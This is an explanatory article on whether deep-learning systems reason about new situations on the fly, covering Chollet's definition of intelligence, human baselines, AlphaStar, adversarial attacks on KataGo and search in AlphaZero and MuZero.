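# Have Deep-Learning Systems Reached Human-Level On-the-Fly Reasoning?

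## What it means to reason on the fly

Deep learning is a way of making software by training neural networks, which consist of many simple, connected arithmetic units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, over many examples until the outputs are right. The method has produced programs that beat champion Go players and programs that write essays, computer code and proofs. These systems do best on material close to what they trained on. Researchers have argued for years over how well they handle other material, and whether they handle it as well as people do.

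On-the-fly reasoning means working out, at the time of decision, what to do in a situation that training did not cover. It is hard to detect partly because a right answer looks the same however a system reached it. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) contrasts two processes a model may use internally, matching a problem against memorised associations and building new representations while solving it. To tell these apart from the answers alone, an observer has to change the situation and see how the system responds.

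### A grid game with a hidden rule

An invented game can serve as an example. It is played on a small grid with a yellow key, a blue key, a locked door and an exit behind the door. The player moves one square at a time, can pick up and put down keys, and can carry both at once. Nobody explains the rules. Throughout training, the yellow key opens the door. Then the designer changes that one rule so that only the blue key works, without changing how the screen looks.

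Memorisation means producing an answer by retrieving it, or a near copy of it, from training data. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines it narrowly as near-exact reproduction of a sequence the model has met before, which tolerates only small surface changes. A program that plays the grid game this way stores a list of moves for each training board: four steps right, pick up, two steps up, forward. After the rule change, it follows the list and walks into a shut door. Even under the old rule, the list would fail if the door moved two squares.

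A precomputed policy is more robust. It maps situations to actions, and it is fixed during training and applied without weighing alternatives during play. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, is the best-known candidate for this description. In the key-and-door game, millions of practice rounds on shuffled boards might leave a network with a policy equivalent to "head for the yellow key, then for the door", which also works on new layouts. Under the new rule, the network carries the yellow key to the door and pushes. The door stays shut and the screen looks the same as before, so the network pushes again.

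Search means comparing possible moves during play by simulating what would follow from each. A searching program can therefore handle a layout that no program or person has met before. But it needs a simulator, and the simulator here still contains the old rule. Every simulated route to the exit runs through the yellow key, so the program picks the shortest of them, fails at the door, plans again and picks the same route. It cannot detect the error in the simulator itself, but if a programmer corrects the one wrong line, it finds the blue-key route at once with no further training.

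When the door doesn't open as expected, a player who can reason on the fly treats the failure as evidence. The door might need the other key, both keys, or a switch somewhere. Picking up the blue key while still holding the yellow one would open the door, but the player wouldn't know whether it needed both keys or just the blue one. A careful player puts the yellow key down first. When the door then opens with the blue key alone, only one explanation is left, and on the next board the player goes straight for the blue key.

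What this player repairs is a world model, an internal or written account of how an environment responds to actions, usable for prediction and planning. The searching program had one too, but someone else supplied it. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, call the building and revising of such an account through interaction "world model induction", and they describe it with Bayes' rule:

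$$P(\Omega \mid e) \propto P(e \mid \Omega)\,P(\Omega)$$

Here $\Omega$ is a candidate world model and $e$ is what the player has observed. After the observation, the player should believe a candidate in proportion to how well it predicted the observation, $P(e \mid \Omega)$, times how plausible it was beforehand, $P(\Omega)$. Prior plausibility matters a lot in the grid game. Anyone who has used keys starts out thinking that "the other key fits" is likely and "the door opens after eleven steps to the left" is very unlikely, and so needs very few experiments. Ying and colleagues concede that a large reactive network trained on sufficiently varied data might also adapt quickly, without a world model, and they treat how far that approach can go as an open empirical question.

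The invented game resembles one in *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022), which presents grid worlds whose rules change partway through training. In that world, the yellow key stops working and the blue key works instead. The agent cannot see the new rule. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a later thesis on the same worlds, stresses that the agent has to run into the change to become aware of it. The policy it learned earlier may then fail until more training teaches it to use the blue key. This is a kind of adaptation, but it comes from changing the weights over many more rounds of play, whereas the player in the invented game needed one failed attempt.

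In another *NovGrid* change, a door that used to need a key is unlocked. An agent that has stopped exploring may keep fetching the key and still win every round, so its failure to notice the change shows up in its move count rather than its success rate. This is a reason to measure action efficiency, meaning how few moves a player needs to complete a game on first meeting it. The measure also helps identify a player that finds the right key only by moving at random.

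### Stored answers and stored procedures

Real systems are messier than these four players, especially language models. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. To make it play a game, software describes the board to it and treats its reply as a move. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Most developers freeze the weights of both before release, and *Memento-Skills* (2026) points out that such a model can then adapt only through its input. This input, called the context, is the text the model can read when it produces its next output, and it works as short-term memory. The harness is the software around the model that passes it observations, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember. If the harness discards the record of each turn, the context won't show that the yellow key failed, and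 the model may try that key on the door again even if it is capable of drawing the right conclusion.

Training can also prepare a system for surprises. Suppose the precomputed policy also has a memory of the current round and has practiced on ten thousand versions of the game in which the working key varies. It might well have learned to drop a key that fails and try the other. Faced with the switch from yellow to blue, it would adapt in a handful of moves and look just like the player who reasoned. It would be using a stored procedure for this type of surprise, even though it had stored no answer to this board. That procedure may be useless if the designer picks a change outside the ten thousand versions, such as a door that opens only after the player has stepped away and waited.

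That makes some simple tests of reasoning weaker than they look. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) bases one on the sensible intuition that when a small edit changes a question's meaning, a model that memorised the answer will tend to repeat it, while a model that reasons will adapt. Rewording the question without changing its meaning should trouble only the model that memorised the answer. But a model that has memorised a procedure can pass both checks, just as someone who has learned long division by rote still gets the right answer when the numbers change.

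*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) gives direct evidence that language models store procedures as well as facts. The researchers looked for the training documents that influenced particular answers from two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 easy mathematical ones on two-step arithmetic, slopes and linear equations. For each of 5 million training documents, the researchers estimated how the probability of the model's answer would change if that document had counted slightly more in training. The answer to a factual question appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. The answer to a mathematical question almost never did, even when it was somewhere in the 5 million documents. Documents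 that influenced the answer to one slope problem tended to influence the answers to others, and many of them demonstrated the method in a formula or in code.

This is strong evidence against the simplest charge, that the models look up answers to sums. It is weaker evidence against the subtler charge that they apply learned procedures, which a sceptic can maintain while accepting all of the findings. The models could already answer the questions reliably, the documents were only a sample of the training data, and Ruis and colleagues limit their conclusion to procedures carried over within a single type of problem.

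The reply to the sceptic is that models can combine the procedures they have learned. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) works from a theory that treats skills as reusable procedures. Under this theory, a model ten times larger handles combinations of $2k$ skills as competently as the original handled combinations of $k$. A stock of 1,000 skills makes more than 41 billion different sets of four, far too many for the training data to have included them all. A model can also use both retrieval and new reasoning in one answer. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) gave reasoning models a searchable store of procedures from earlier solutions to consult while working on a problem, and they got better at mathematics, science and coding, as people do with a good handbook.

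Recombining learned material is stronger evidence of on-the-fly reasoning when the problem is further from the training data, and developers can reduce that distance. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs reasoning tests for AI, describes a method in which developers have a model generate puzzles of the tested type, keep the solutions that an automatic checker confirms, train on the written reasoning, and repeat, for up to millions of puzzles. Even if the test puzzles remain secret, the model has then trained on so many similar ones that it has little left to work out. Contamination, the presence of test problems or close variants of them in training data, can therefore occur without any leaked answers. When the test problems are this close to the training data, success may show no more than what psychologists call near transfer. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning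 Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) gives the example of someone who has only ever driven a Toyota Camry but can drive a Honda Accord without a lesson.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

François Chollet (2019), then an engineer at Google, tried to turn this notion of distance into a definition. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* he argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can obtain skill by other means. They can write the solution in by hand. They can also supply so many examples that a lookup table returning the nearest stored case would play well. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. Without its weighting terms and its sum over possible training histories, his formula comes to this:

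$$\text{intelligence} \;\sim\; \text{average over tasks of}\;\; \frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Priors are the task-relevant information the system already has, and experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is roughly how much of a good solution can't be learned from the training situations. A program that masters the blue-key rule after one failed attempt scores high, while one that needs another million rounds scores close to zero, even if it ends up just as skilled. Chollet defines these quantities in terms of the shortest computer program that solves a task, which nobody can compute in general, so any benchmark has to use a substitute such as the number of moves.

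The definition also separates the system that learns from the program it produces. In Chollet's scheme, an intelligent system generates a "skill program", and a test then evaluates that program without letting it learn further. The trained grid-game policy is a skill program in this sense, and any intelligence lay in the process that made it.

Chollet's levels of generalisation grade how much novelty a system can handle. A program that plays noughts and crosses by running through every possible position does not generalise at all, since nothing about the game is uncertain to it. Local generalisation covers new cases of a known task, such as new layouts under the yellow-key rule. Broad generalisation covers a whole category of related tasks, including situations the system's makers did not foresee. A household robot that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen would qualify, and so would a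 program that could learn any grid game with a hidden mechanic. Extreme generalisation extends to entirely new kinds of task that share only abstract features with anything the system has met before. Humans were Chollet's only certain example of this level.

The developer's foresight matters in this scheme because a problem can be new to the system but not to its developer. Suppose the programmer of the grid game suspects that the key will change and adds a line of code that fetches the other key if the door stays shut. The program then succeeds under a rule that is new to it, but only because the programmer anticipated the change. Chollet calls this system-centric generalisation and asks instead for developer-aware generalisation, where the situation is new to both the system and its developer. ARC Prize likewise defines artificial general intelligence as a system that matches human learning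 efficiency on problems that are new to it and that its developers did not anticipate.

In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a written dialogue about Chollet's proposal, one speaker doubts that so broad a concept as intelligence can be reduced to efficiency in acquiring skills, but grants that such efficiency is a sign of it. That weaker claim is enough for judging on-the-fly reasoning. The harder practical problem is measuring the denominator, what each side brings to the task. A person comes to the key-and-door game after a lifetime of using keys and doors, and a language model comes to it after reading countless descriptions of games that use them, so their starting points are hard to compare. Chollet holds that a fair comparison requires both sides to have similar priors and similar practice. *ARC-AGI-3* bans pictures of keys from its games for the same reason.

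### What "human-level" leaves unsaid

Calling a system human-level means little unless one knows which people it was compared with, what the testers measured, what help each side had, and how wide a range of tasks the test covered.

Proposals differ on which people AI systems should be compared with. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. In practice, studies often fall short of this. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) criticises the use of people who were easy to recruit, such as graduate students and collaborators, and *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) points to tests of "human-like" performance that collected no human data. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI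 systems, hired professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average, but they succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* used members of the public. The human baseline, the result against which a system is scored, also depends on which players are counted. If the testers drop everyone who gave up, the typical remaining player is better than the typical player in the original group.

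Whether a person or a program does better can depend on the measure. Suppose a person finishes the grid game in 40 moves and three minutes, and a program finishes it in 400 moves and two seconds. Both succeed, but the program is much faster and the person uses far fewer moves. Either could be cheaper, depending on the price of computing. METR measures task difficulty by how long skilled people take, whereas the ARC-AGI-3 score, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), compares move counts. Chollet also lists risk as a kind of efficiency, which matters when a wrong move can end the game.

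It is hard to give people and machines equal help. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* asks that both get the same instructions and access to tools. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems that build other AI systems, two people attempted each task to set a human baseline, and both could use Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. This matched the machine's conditions as closely as the testers could manage, but the resulting baseline is for people working with AI. Memory differs too. A person playing the grid game remembers the failed key, while a language model has only what the harness keeps in its context. People disagree about whether a harness that keeps good notes gives the model an unfair advantage or only restores parity, and the answer can change what a score means.

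Range is the easiest of the four to forget. A program can be superhuman at Go and useless at everything else, and even a broader test only samples tasks that somebody chose. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* attributes part of the contradiction between headlines comparing people and machines to which tasks were tested and which people were sampled. It suggests replacing the single "average person" with the whole spread of human performance, worked out separately for each capability and level of difficulty. On that scale, a system might rank above nearly everyone at planning a route to the exit but below most people at noticing that the key no longer works.

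## Game-playing systems whose strategies were learned in training

AlphaStar beat professional StarCraft players in December 2018. Its odd mistakes led people to argue over whether it reasoned or only carried out strategies it had learned in training. From 2022, researchers studied a similar question in Go programs by building opponents unlike any the programs had faced. These systems predate today's reasoning models, but they remain useful cases because each learned a single game and had stopped learning by the time people played against it, which makes it easier to tell what its training had covered.

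### How AlphaStar learned StarCraft II

In StarCraft II, two players simultaneously gather resources, put up buildings and raise armies, and each tries to destroy the other's base. Each controls one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, which have different units. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units, so they must scout to learn what the opponent is building. *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's announcement of its program of that name, reports that a player has about $10^{26}$ legal actions at a typical moment.

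AlphaStar is a neural network that takes in a list of the visible units and their properties and outputs the next command without using search. One of its components carries information forward from earlier in the game.

DeepMind trained AlphaStar in two stages. In the first, the network learned to imitate human players from anonymised game recordings released by Blizzard, StarCraft's publisher. After this stage, it won 95% of its games against the built-in "Elite" opponent, which plays at about the "gold" level, a middling human rank.

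The second stage used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network's weights so that actions that led to wins become more likely. StarCraft resembles rock-paper-scissors in having no single best strategy, and an agent that trains only against its newest rival can lose the ability to beat older ones. DeepMind therefore set up a league in which copies of the imitating network played one another and had their weights updated according to the results. Over time, DeepMind froze existing agents, kept them as opponents and branched new agents off them. It also gave agents different goals. One might have to beat a particular rival, while another had to beat a range of rivals and build many units of a certain type. Risky surprise attacks did well early on but fell out of use later. After 14 days, in which an agent could play up to 200 years of StarCraft, DeepMind picked the mixture of agents that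 was hardest to exploit.

The AlphaStar agents first beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0. After another week of training, they beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, one of the ten strongest Protoss players, by the same score. All ten games were Protoss against Protoss on one map, although TLO normally played Zerg. In January 2019, MaNa won a live exhibition game against a new agent that had trained for only seven days and had to move a camera around the map, as people do. Korzekwa (2019) reports a different agent in each of these eleven games in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, an analysis for the research group AI Impacts, so neither man could learn one agent's habits and use them in the next game.

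That summer DeepMind entered a more restricted version anonymously in the European online rankings. *Rethinking of AlphaStar* (Liu, 2021), a critical study based on 90 replays and a small-scale reproduction of the program, reports that the final version covered all three races, reached the top rank, Grandmaster, and placed above 99.8% of players. Liu also points out how much this version relied on human games. It started by imitating them, earned extra reward for matching the build order and unit counts of a recorded human game, and was penalized when its choices strayed from those of the imitating network. These aids improved the training but discouraged AlphaStar from exploring strategies that people didn't already use.

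OpenAI Five learned the team game Dota 2 through reinforcement learning, playing against current and past versions of itself. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions. Like AlphaStar, it chose its actions without search.

### Whether such agents only reproduce the results of reasoning

In November 2019 one critic, who had long followed professional StarCraft, argued that AlphaStar was an impressive piece of reinforcement learning with very little strategy in it. The argument has four steps:

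1. A player who reasons about causes thinks ahead: if I did X, my opponent could do Y, so I had better do X′.
2. AlphaStar's training never takes that step. When an agent in the league learns Y, the agents that play X start losing, and agents that play X′ replace them.
3. The agent left at the end does what the reasoner would have done, but training got there by removing dominated strategies, meaning strategies that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. It has to repeat this at every fork in the tree of moves and countermoves.
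4. StarCraft has so many forks that exploring as much of the tree as people do would take more computing power than even DeepMind could afford.

The critic concluded that AlphaStar would have no good response to strategies that never arose in the league, and would be poor at plans that depend on what a scout finds, which Zerg players rely on heavily. AlphaStar's Zerg agents had settled on early attacks that a prepared opponent could stop easily, so its Protoss and Terran agents had never practiced against a Zerg that played for the late game.

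Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that causal reasoning looks like just another type of computation. If so, training could eventually produce it by repeatedly adjusting a network's weights, even though the training process itself does no reasoning. He pointed to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, whose network plays Go at a professional level without search, including in positions that never came up in training. He asked what distinguishes this from "if I see X, I do Y". The critic conceded that training could in principle produce an agent that learns and reasons for itself, but thought this would be too expensive with the methods of the time. Christiano agreed that it would be expensive. AlphaStar's policy had about 80 million weights, and his best guess was that matching a person would take between a trillion and a quadrillion.

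Another participant in the discussion thought the Go example was unfair because AlphaZero's network had trained on the results of search, and so had learned from games simulated during search as well as from games it played. Hidden information and the number of possible actions rule out that kind of search in StarCraft. The reply was that search lets a network train with less compute, perhaps by a factor of ten, but doesn't change what it can learn.

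Christiano's reply refutes the claim that training can never produce a network that reasons about causes. The argument's third step describes how the policy came about, and we can't infer from that what the finished network computes. But the reply doesn't show that AlphaStar's network did reason about causes. Evidence for that has to come from how it played when something unfamiliar happened.

Liu found several examples in the replays. In one, the opponent tried a "cannon rush", secretly building gun towers beside the enemy base. AlphaStar had learned to defend against the usual form, but this opponent placed a cannon inside a narrow space with two other buildings. AlphaStar's workers got separated and failed to destroy the cannon in time, and AlphaStar lost. In another game, its army ran into Lurkers, units that attack while invisible. AlphaStar had what it needed to build a detector, which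 would have revealed them, but its army advanced and retreated for minutes instead. A third opponent walled off an entrance with buildings, and AlphaStar's troops ran back and forth in front of them. AlphaStar behaved much like the hypothetical network that keeps taking the yellow key to a door the key no longer opens.

These games fit the critic's prediction well, but they are selected examples, and Liu doesn't report how often AlphaStar responded well to a new tactic. He also grants that longer training might have helped against the altered cannon rush, though it would have done so by adding another prepared response.

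### Speed and precision in the human comparison

A program with such gaps could still beat nearly everyone, partly because it controlled its units so well. In StarCraft, a player with the smaller army can win a battle by moving each unit quickly and at the right moment. If AlphaStar won that way, a 5–0 score is weaker evidence of good decisions than it appears.

DeepMind argued that AlphaStar beat the two professionals through better decisions rather than speed. It cited AlphaStar's average of about 280 actions per minute, which was lower than either player's, its average reaction time of 350 milliseconds, and the strong internal results of the camera version. The company later added that AlphaStar's bursts of useful actions were sometimes faster than those of both players.

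Bursts of speed mattered more than average speed. Korzekwa analyzed AlphaStar's second game against MaNa in five-second stretches. MaNa peaked at 615 actions per minute, above AlphaStar's 495, but he did so early in the game by switching between groups of units without giving them orders. AlphaStar peaked while giving precise commands to individual units in the battle that probably decided the game. In 15 games between professionals, Korzekwa found that combat peaks were mostly between 200 and 350. He found no player clearly above 400 to 450 after excluding repeated clicks and orders to buildings. In its wins over MaNa, AlphaStar's combat peak was never much below 500.

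AlphaStar also saw the whole map at once in those games, except for what the fog of war hid from both players. Korzekwa thinks it probably won through speed, but he judged by eye which actions counted as combat and says he is not an expert at the game. He also thinks more training might have produced a slower agent that could still beat professionals.

DeepMind tightened the limits on AlphaStar for the ranked games of 2019, which makes the Grandmaster result a better comparison with human play, though still not an equal one. In the Protoss replays, Liu found that human opponents made more actions per minute than AlphaStar (247 against 200) but fewer useful ones (154 against 182). AlphaStar could also still select its own units outside the camera's view, and it never clicked on the wrong unit in a crowd. Its Grandmaster rank therefore shows a high level of play overall, but not how much of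 that came from strategy and how much from control.

### An opponent built to be unfamiliar

Go avoids these complications because both players see the whole board and physical speed gives no advantage. The players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public when researchers began to attack it, learned by playing against itself. Its network proposes moves and estimates who will win. KataGo can play directly from the network, which makes it a precomputed policy, or it can add search, which examines a set number of positions, called visits, before each move.

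In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, because its aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. When it looked ahead, it predicted KataGo's replies by querying KataGo's network, but it could not read the network's weights. Because the adversary started from random weights and would have lost almost every game against KataGo at full strength, the researchers first trained it against early, weak versions, moved on to stronger ones as it started to win, and finally gave KataGo more and more search.

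The first adversary won by getting KataGo, playing without search, to pass while behind under the scoring rules used for computer Go. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game. It won 99.9% of its games and was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a hand-written rule to block such passes, and this adversary lost all 1,000 test games. They trained another adversary against the patched program.

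The second adversary exposed a deeper weakness. It won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search, and 95.7% of 1,052 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than any human player. Against the unpatched program, the adversary won 97.3% of games at 4,096 positions per move, 82% at one million and 72% at ten million, although the last two figures come from only 50 games each. Examining ten million positions takes more than an hour per move on good home hardware. Training this adversary took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

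The adversary won by drawing KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounding the ring from outside and capturing all of it. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and that estimate often collapsed just one move before the capture. KataGo could easily have saved the ring by capturing the small group inside it first. More search helped somewhat, but the losing move can come many moves before the capture, and the network's estimates continue to rate the ring as safe until the search extends that far.

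The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professional Go players. But the adversary is a poor player, and it loses to human amateurs whom professionals would easily beat. So its wins over KataGo can't mean that Wang and colleagues had simply trained a better program.

People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server without computer help. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a handicap that would make a human professional virtually certain to beat anyone. Other players later reproduced the attack on KataGo and on four other Go programs. With no further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two of those four programs.

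KataGo clearly hadn't memorised its games, since it plays superbly in countless positions that weren't in its training. Its learned judgement of whether a group of stones is safe worked in almost all the positions that self-play reached, but failed when the group formed a ring. This supports the critic's prediction about unfamiliar opponents better than the StarCraft replays do, because the researchers deliberately built an unfamiliar opponent and counted every game.

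### Attempts to close the gap

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions where a ring was forming. Within months the original adversary hardly ever won. But when Wang and colleagues trained it further against the repaired program, its win rate at 4,096 visits rose back to 47%.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, studied later versions of this defence and added two of their own. In the first, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained a new adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that this design might explain the trouble with large rings, so the researchers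 trained a program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The new program won two of three games against professionals.

Fresh attacks beat all three defences:

| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
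| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | new ring attack | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | new ring attack | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | last adversary of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly offers two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. The other attacks are all variants of the ring attack. They look alike to a person, and someone who can beat one can almost certainly beat them all. The defended programs had learned to handle the variants included in their training but had not learned what those variants had in common.

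The defences made attacks require more computing power, and some attacks worked only against limited search. The separately trained ring attack's success rate fell from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096. Any fixed attack also took relatively little computing power to defend against. In the arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to stop them, so Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might work.

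Some researchers suspect that self-play leaves programs weak in unfamiliar positions, because a program that plays only equally strong opponents gains little from exploring such positions. They suggest training against a varied population, as in AlphaStar's league. But AlphaStar also had trouble with unfamiliar tactics, so this remedy may have limited effect.

Later work has continued on both defence and attack. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that combining convolutional and transformer layers in one network cut the ring attack's average success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. That is a large improvement, but known attacks are easier to defend against than new ones. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method for finding situations where a game-playing agent fails, without training an opponent or depending on how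 the agent works internally. Finding failures with less computation could ease the bottleneck that held back the arms race, but it doesn't by itself give an agent a way to respond to a failure during play.

### Whether human experts have comparable blind spots

Tseng and colleagues judge their programs by a standard they call human robustness. A program fails this standard if a person of ordinary skill could take over at some point and, without hindsight, reliably do much better. All the defended programs fail, because an amateur could stop the attacks almost every time.

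This shows that people don't share KataGo's blind spot, but they may have others. The adversary trained for the equivalent of more than 2,000 days on a single graphics processor, against an opponent that never changed. No human expert could sit through an equivalent search, and any expert who tried would learn from the losses. Professionals can also be surprised. After his defeat, TLO said that AlphaStar had used strategies he hadn't thought of. Expertise might even create weaknesses. Tseng and colleagues mention beginners who waste moves capturing stones that are already lost, a habit that blocks some attacks but disappears as the player improves.

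The clearer difference is that human players adapt after a first loss. Korzekwa observes that nobody wins professional StarCraft tournaments by getting an opponent to make the same obvious mistake over and over. Pelrine beat the KataGo bot in just that way, because a program with fixed weights carries nothing over from one game to the next. A person who had lost a ring of stones once would start watching for rings. Tseng and colleagues suggest a similar defence for programs, in which the program keeps being updated while an adversary is still learning how to beat it.

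## Search and learned look-ahead during play

KataGo searches through positions that may never have come up in any game, so "it learned its strategies in training" describes a program that searches less accurately than it describes AlphaStar. Researchers can measure how much calculation during play adds to a program's strength by switching the search off. Finding out whether a network can look ahead without a search program is harder.

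### How AlphaZero searches

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, introduced AlphaZero, which DeepMind trained separately for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). Its network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move, known as the prior, and a value, which estimates how the game will end. AlphaZero uses both to guide Monte Carlo tree search, a method that builds a tree of possible continuations through many short simulations. Each simulation has four steps:

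1. Selection: starting from the current position, the program follows moves already in the tree, taking the highest-scoring move each time.
2. Expansion: when it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet, it adds that position.
3. Evaluation: the network estimates the new position's value and supplies priors for the moves available there.
4. Backup: the program returns along the path and updates the visit count and average value of every move on it.

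Silver and colleagues describe the selection rule in words. It favours moves with few visits, high priors and high values. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, give a formula, with constants that they carried over from AlphaZero for board games:

$$\text{score}(a) = Q(a) + P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)}\left(c_1 + \log\frac{N + c_2 + 1}{c_2}\right)$$

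Here $Q(a)$ is the average value of the simulations that went through move $a$, $P(a)$ is its prior, $N(a)$ is its visit count, and $N$ is the total number of visits to all moves from this position. The constants are $c_1 = 1.25$ and $c_2 = 19{,}652$, so the bracket stays close to 1.25 in a short search. $Q(a)$ rewards moves that have gone well so far. The rest of the formula rewards moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as visits to the move accumulate.

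Suppose that in a chess position the network gives a queen capture a prior of 0.8 and a quiet rook move a prior of 0.2. Values run from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win. After 50 simulations, the capture has 40 visits and the rook move has 10, and both average 0.60. The capture's score is $0.60 + 0.8 \times (\sqrt{50}/41) \times 1.253 = 0.773$, just above the rook move's, so simulation 51 follows the capture. It reaches a new position where the opponent has trapped the queen, and the network values that position at 0.10. Backup lowers the capture's average to $(40 \times 0.60 + 0.10)/41 = 0.588$.

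| Move | Simulations so far | Visits | Average value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen capture | 50 | 40 | 0.600 | 0.773 |
| Rook move | 50 | 10 | 0.600 | 0.761 |
| Queen capture | 51 | 41 | 0.588 | 0.758 |
| Rook move | 51 | 10 | 0.600 | 0.763 |

The one bad result only shifts the next simulation to the rook move, which now scores higher. But the search chooses the opponent's replies with the same formula, from the opponent's side, so later simulations of the capture will run into the queen trap more and more often. If the capture's average falls to 0.40 while the rook move stays at 0.60, then after 800 simulations the capture will have roughly 137 visits and the rook move 663. AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits, so it chooses the rook move even though its network preferred the capture by four to one.

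Search also shapes the network during training. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move in games against itself, and DeepMind adjusted the weights so that the priors moved closer to the search's visit counts and the values closer to the final results. In chess this took 44 million games. The simulations depend on knowing what each move does, which AlphaZero didn't have to learn because DeepMind supplied perfect knowledge of the rules.

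### How much strength search adds

In a 100-game match at one minute per move, AlphaZero won 28 games against the chess program Stockfish 8, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. AlphaZero used its neural network to concentrate on a few promising lines, but the match doesn't show how much the network and the search each contributed.

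Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues made that comparison in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). Their tournament included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design, each with and without search. The table gives their Elo ratings. The difference between two players' ratings predicts their results against each other.

| Program | Priors only | Values only | With 400 simulations per move |
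|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Search made AlphaZero 693 Elo points stronger than it was when playing from its priors alone. Under the usual Elo formula, a player with that lead would expect to take about 98% of the points. With search, it completely solved 95.6% of the chess puzzles, up from 56.1%. The gain over playing from values alone is smaller, at 478 points, partly because a program that plays by values has to score the position after every legal move and so already looks one move ahead. Much of the strength of these programs therefore comes from calculation they do on the current position.

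### MuZero's learned simulator

AlphaZero needs a game's rules to search it. Schrittwieser and colleagues built MuZero to remove that requirement. MuZero learns three functions. The first turns recent observations, such as the last few Go boards, into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. The second, called the dynamics function, takes a hidden state and a candidate move, and outputs the next hidden state and any points scored. The third predicts priors and a value from a hidden state. MuZero then runs much the same tree search as AlphaZero, but it steps through hidden states instead of real positions.

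Training compares MuZero's predictions, up to five moves ahead, with the points scored, the moves the search preferred and the later results. The hidden state has to support those predictions but doesn't have to resemble the board. MuZero still gets the list of legal moves in the current position from the game. It has no such list inside the search tree, where it learns not to predict moves that never occur.

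In Go, MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero's strength. Searching with its learned model worked as well as searching with a perfect simulator, even at ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training. On 57 Atari video games, MuZero reached a median score of 2,041% of the level of human testers, but search during play helped much less than in Go. Scores stopped improving at around 100 simulations, and MuZero played well even with one simulation, which amounts to following the network's priors. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that the Atari models were less accurate, and suggest that by the end of training the priors already included the benefits of search.

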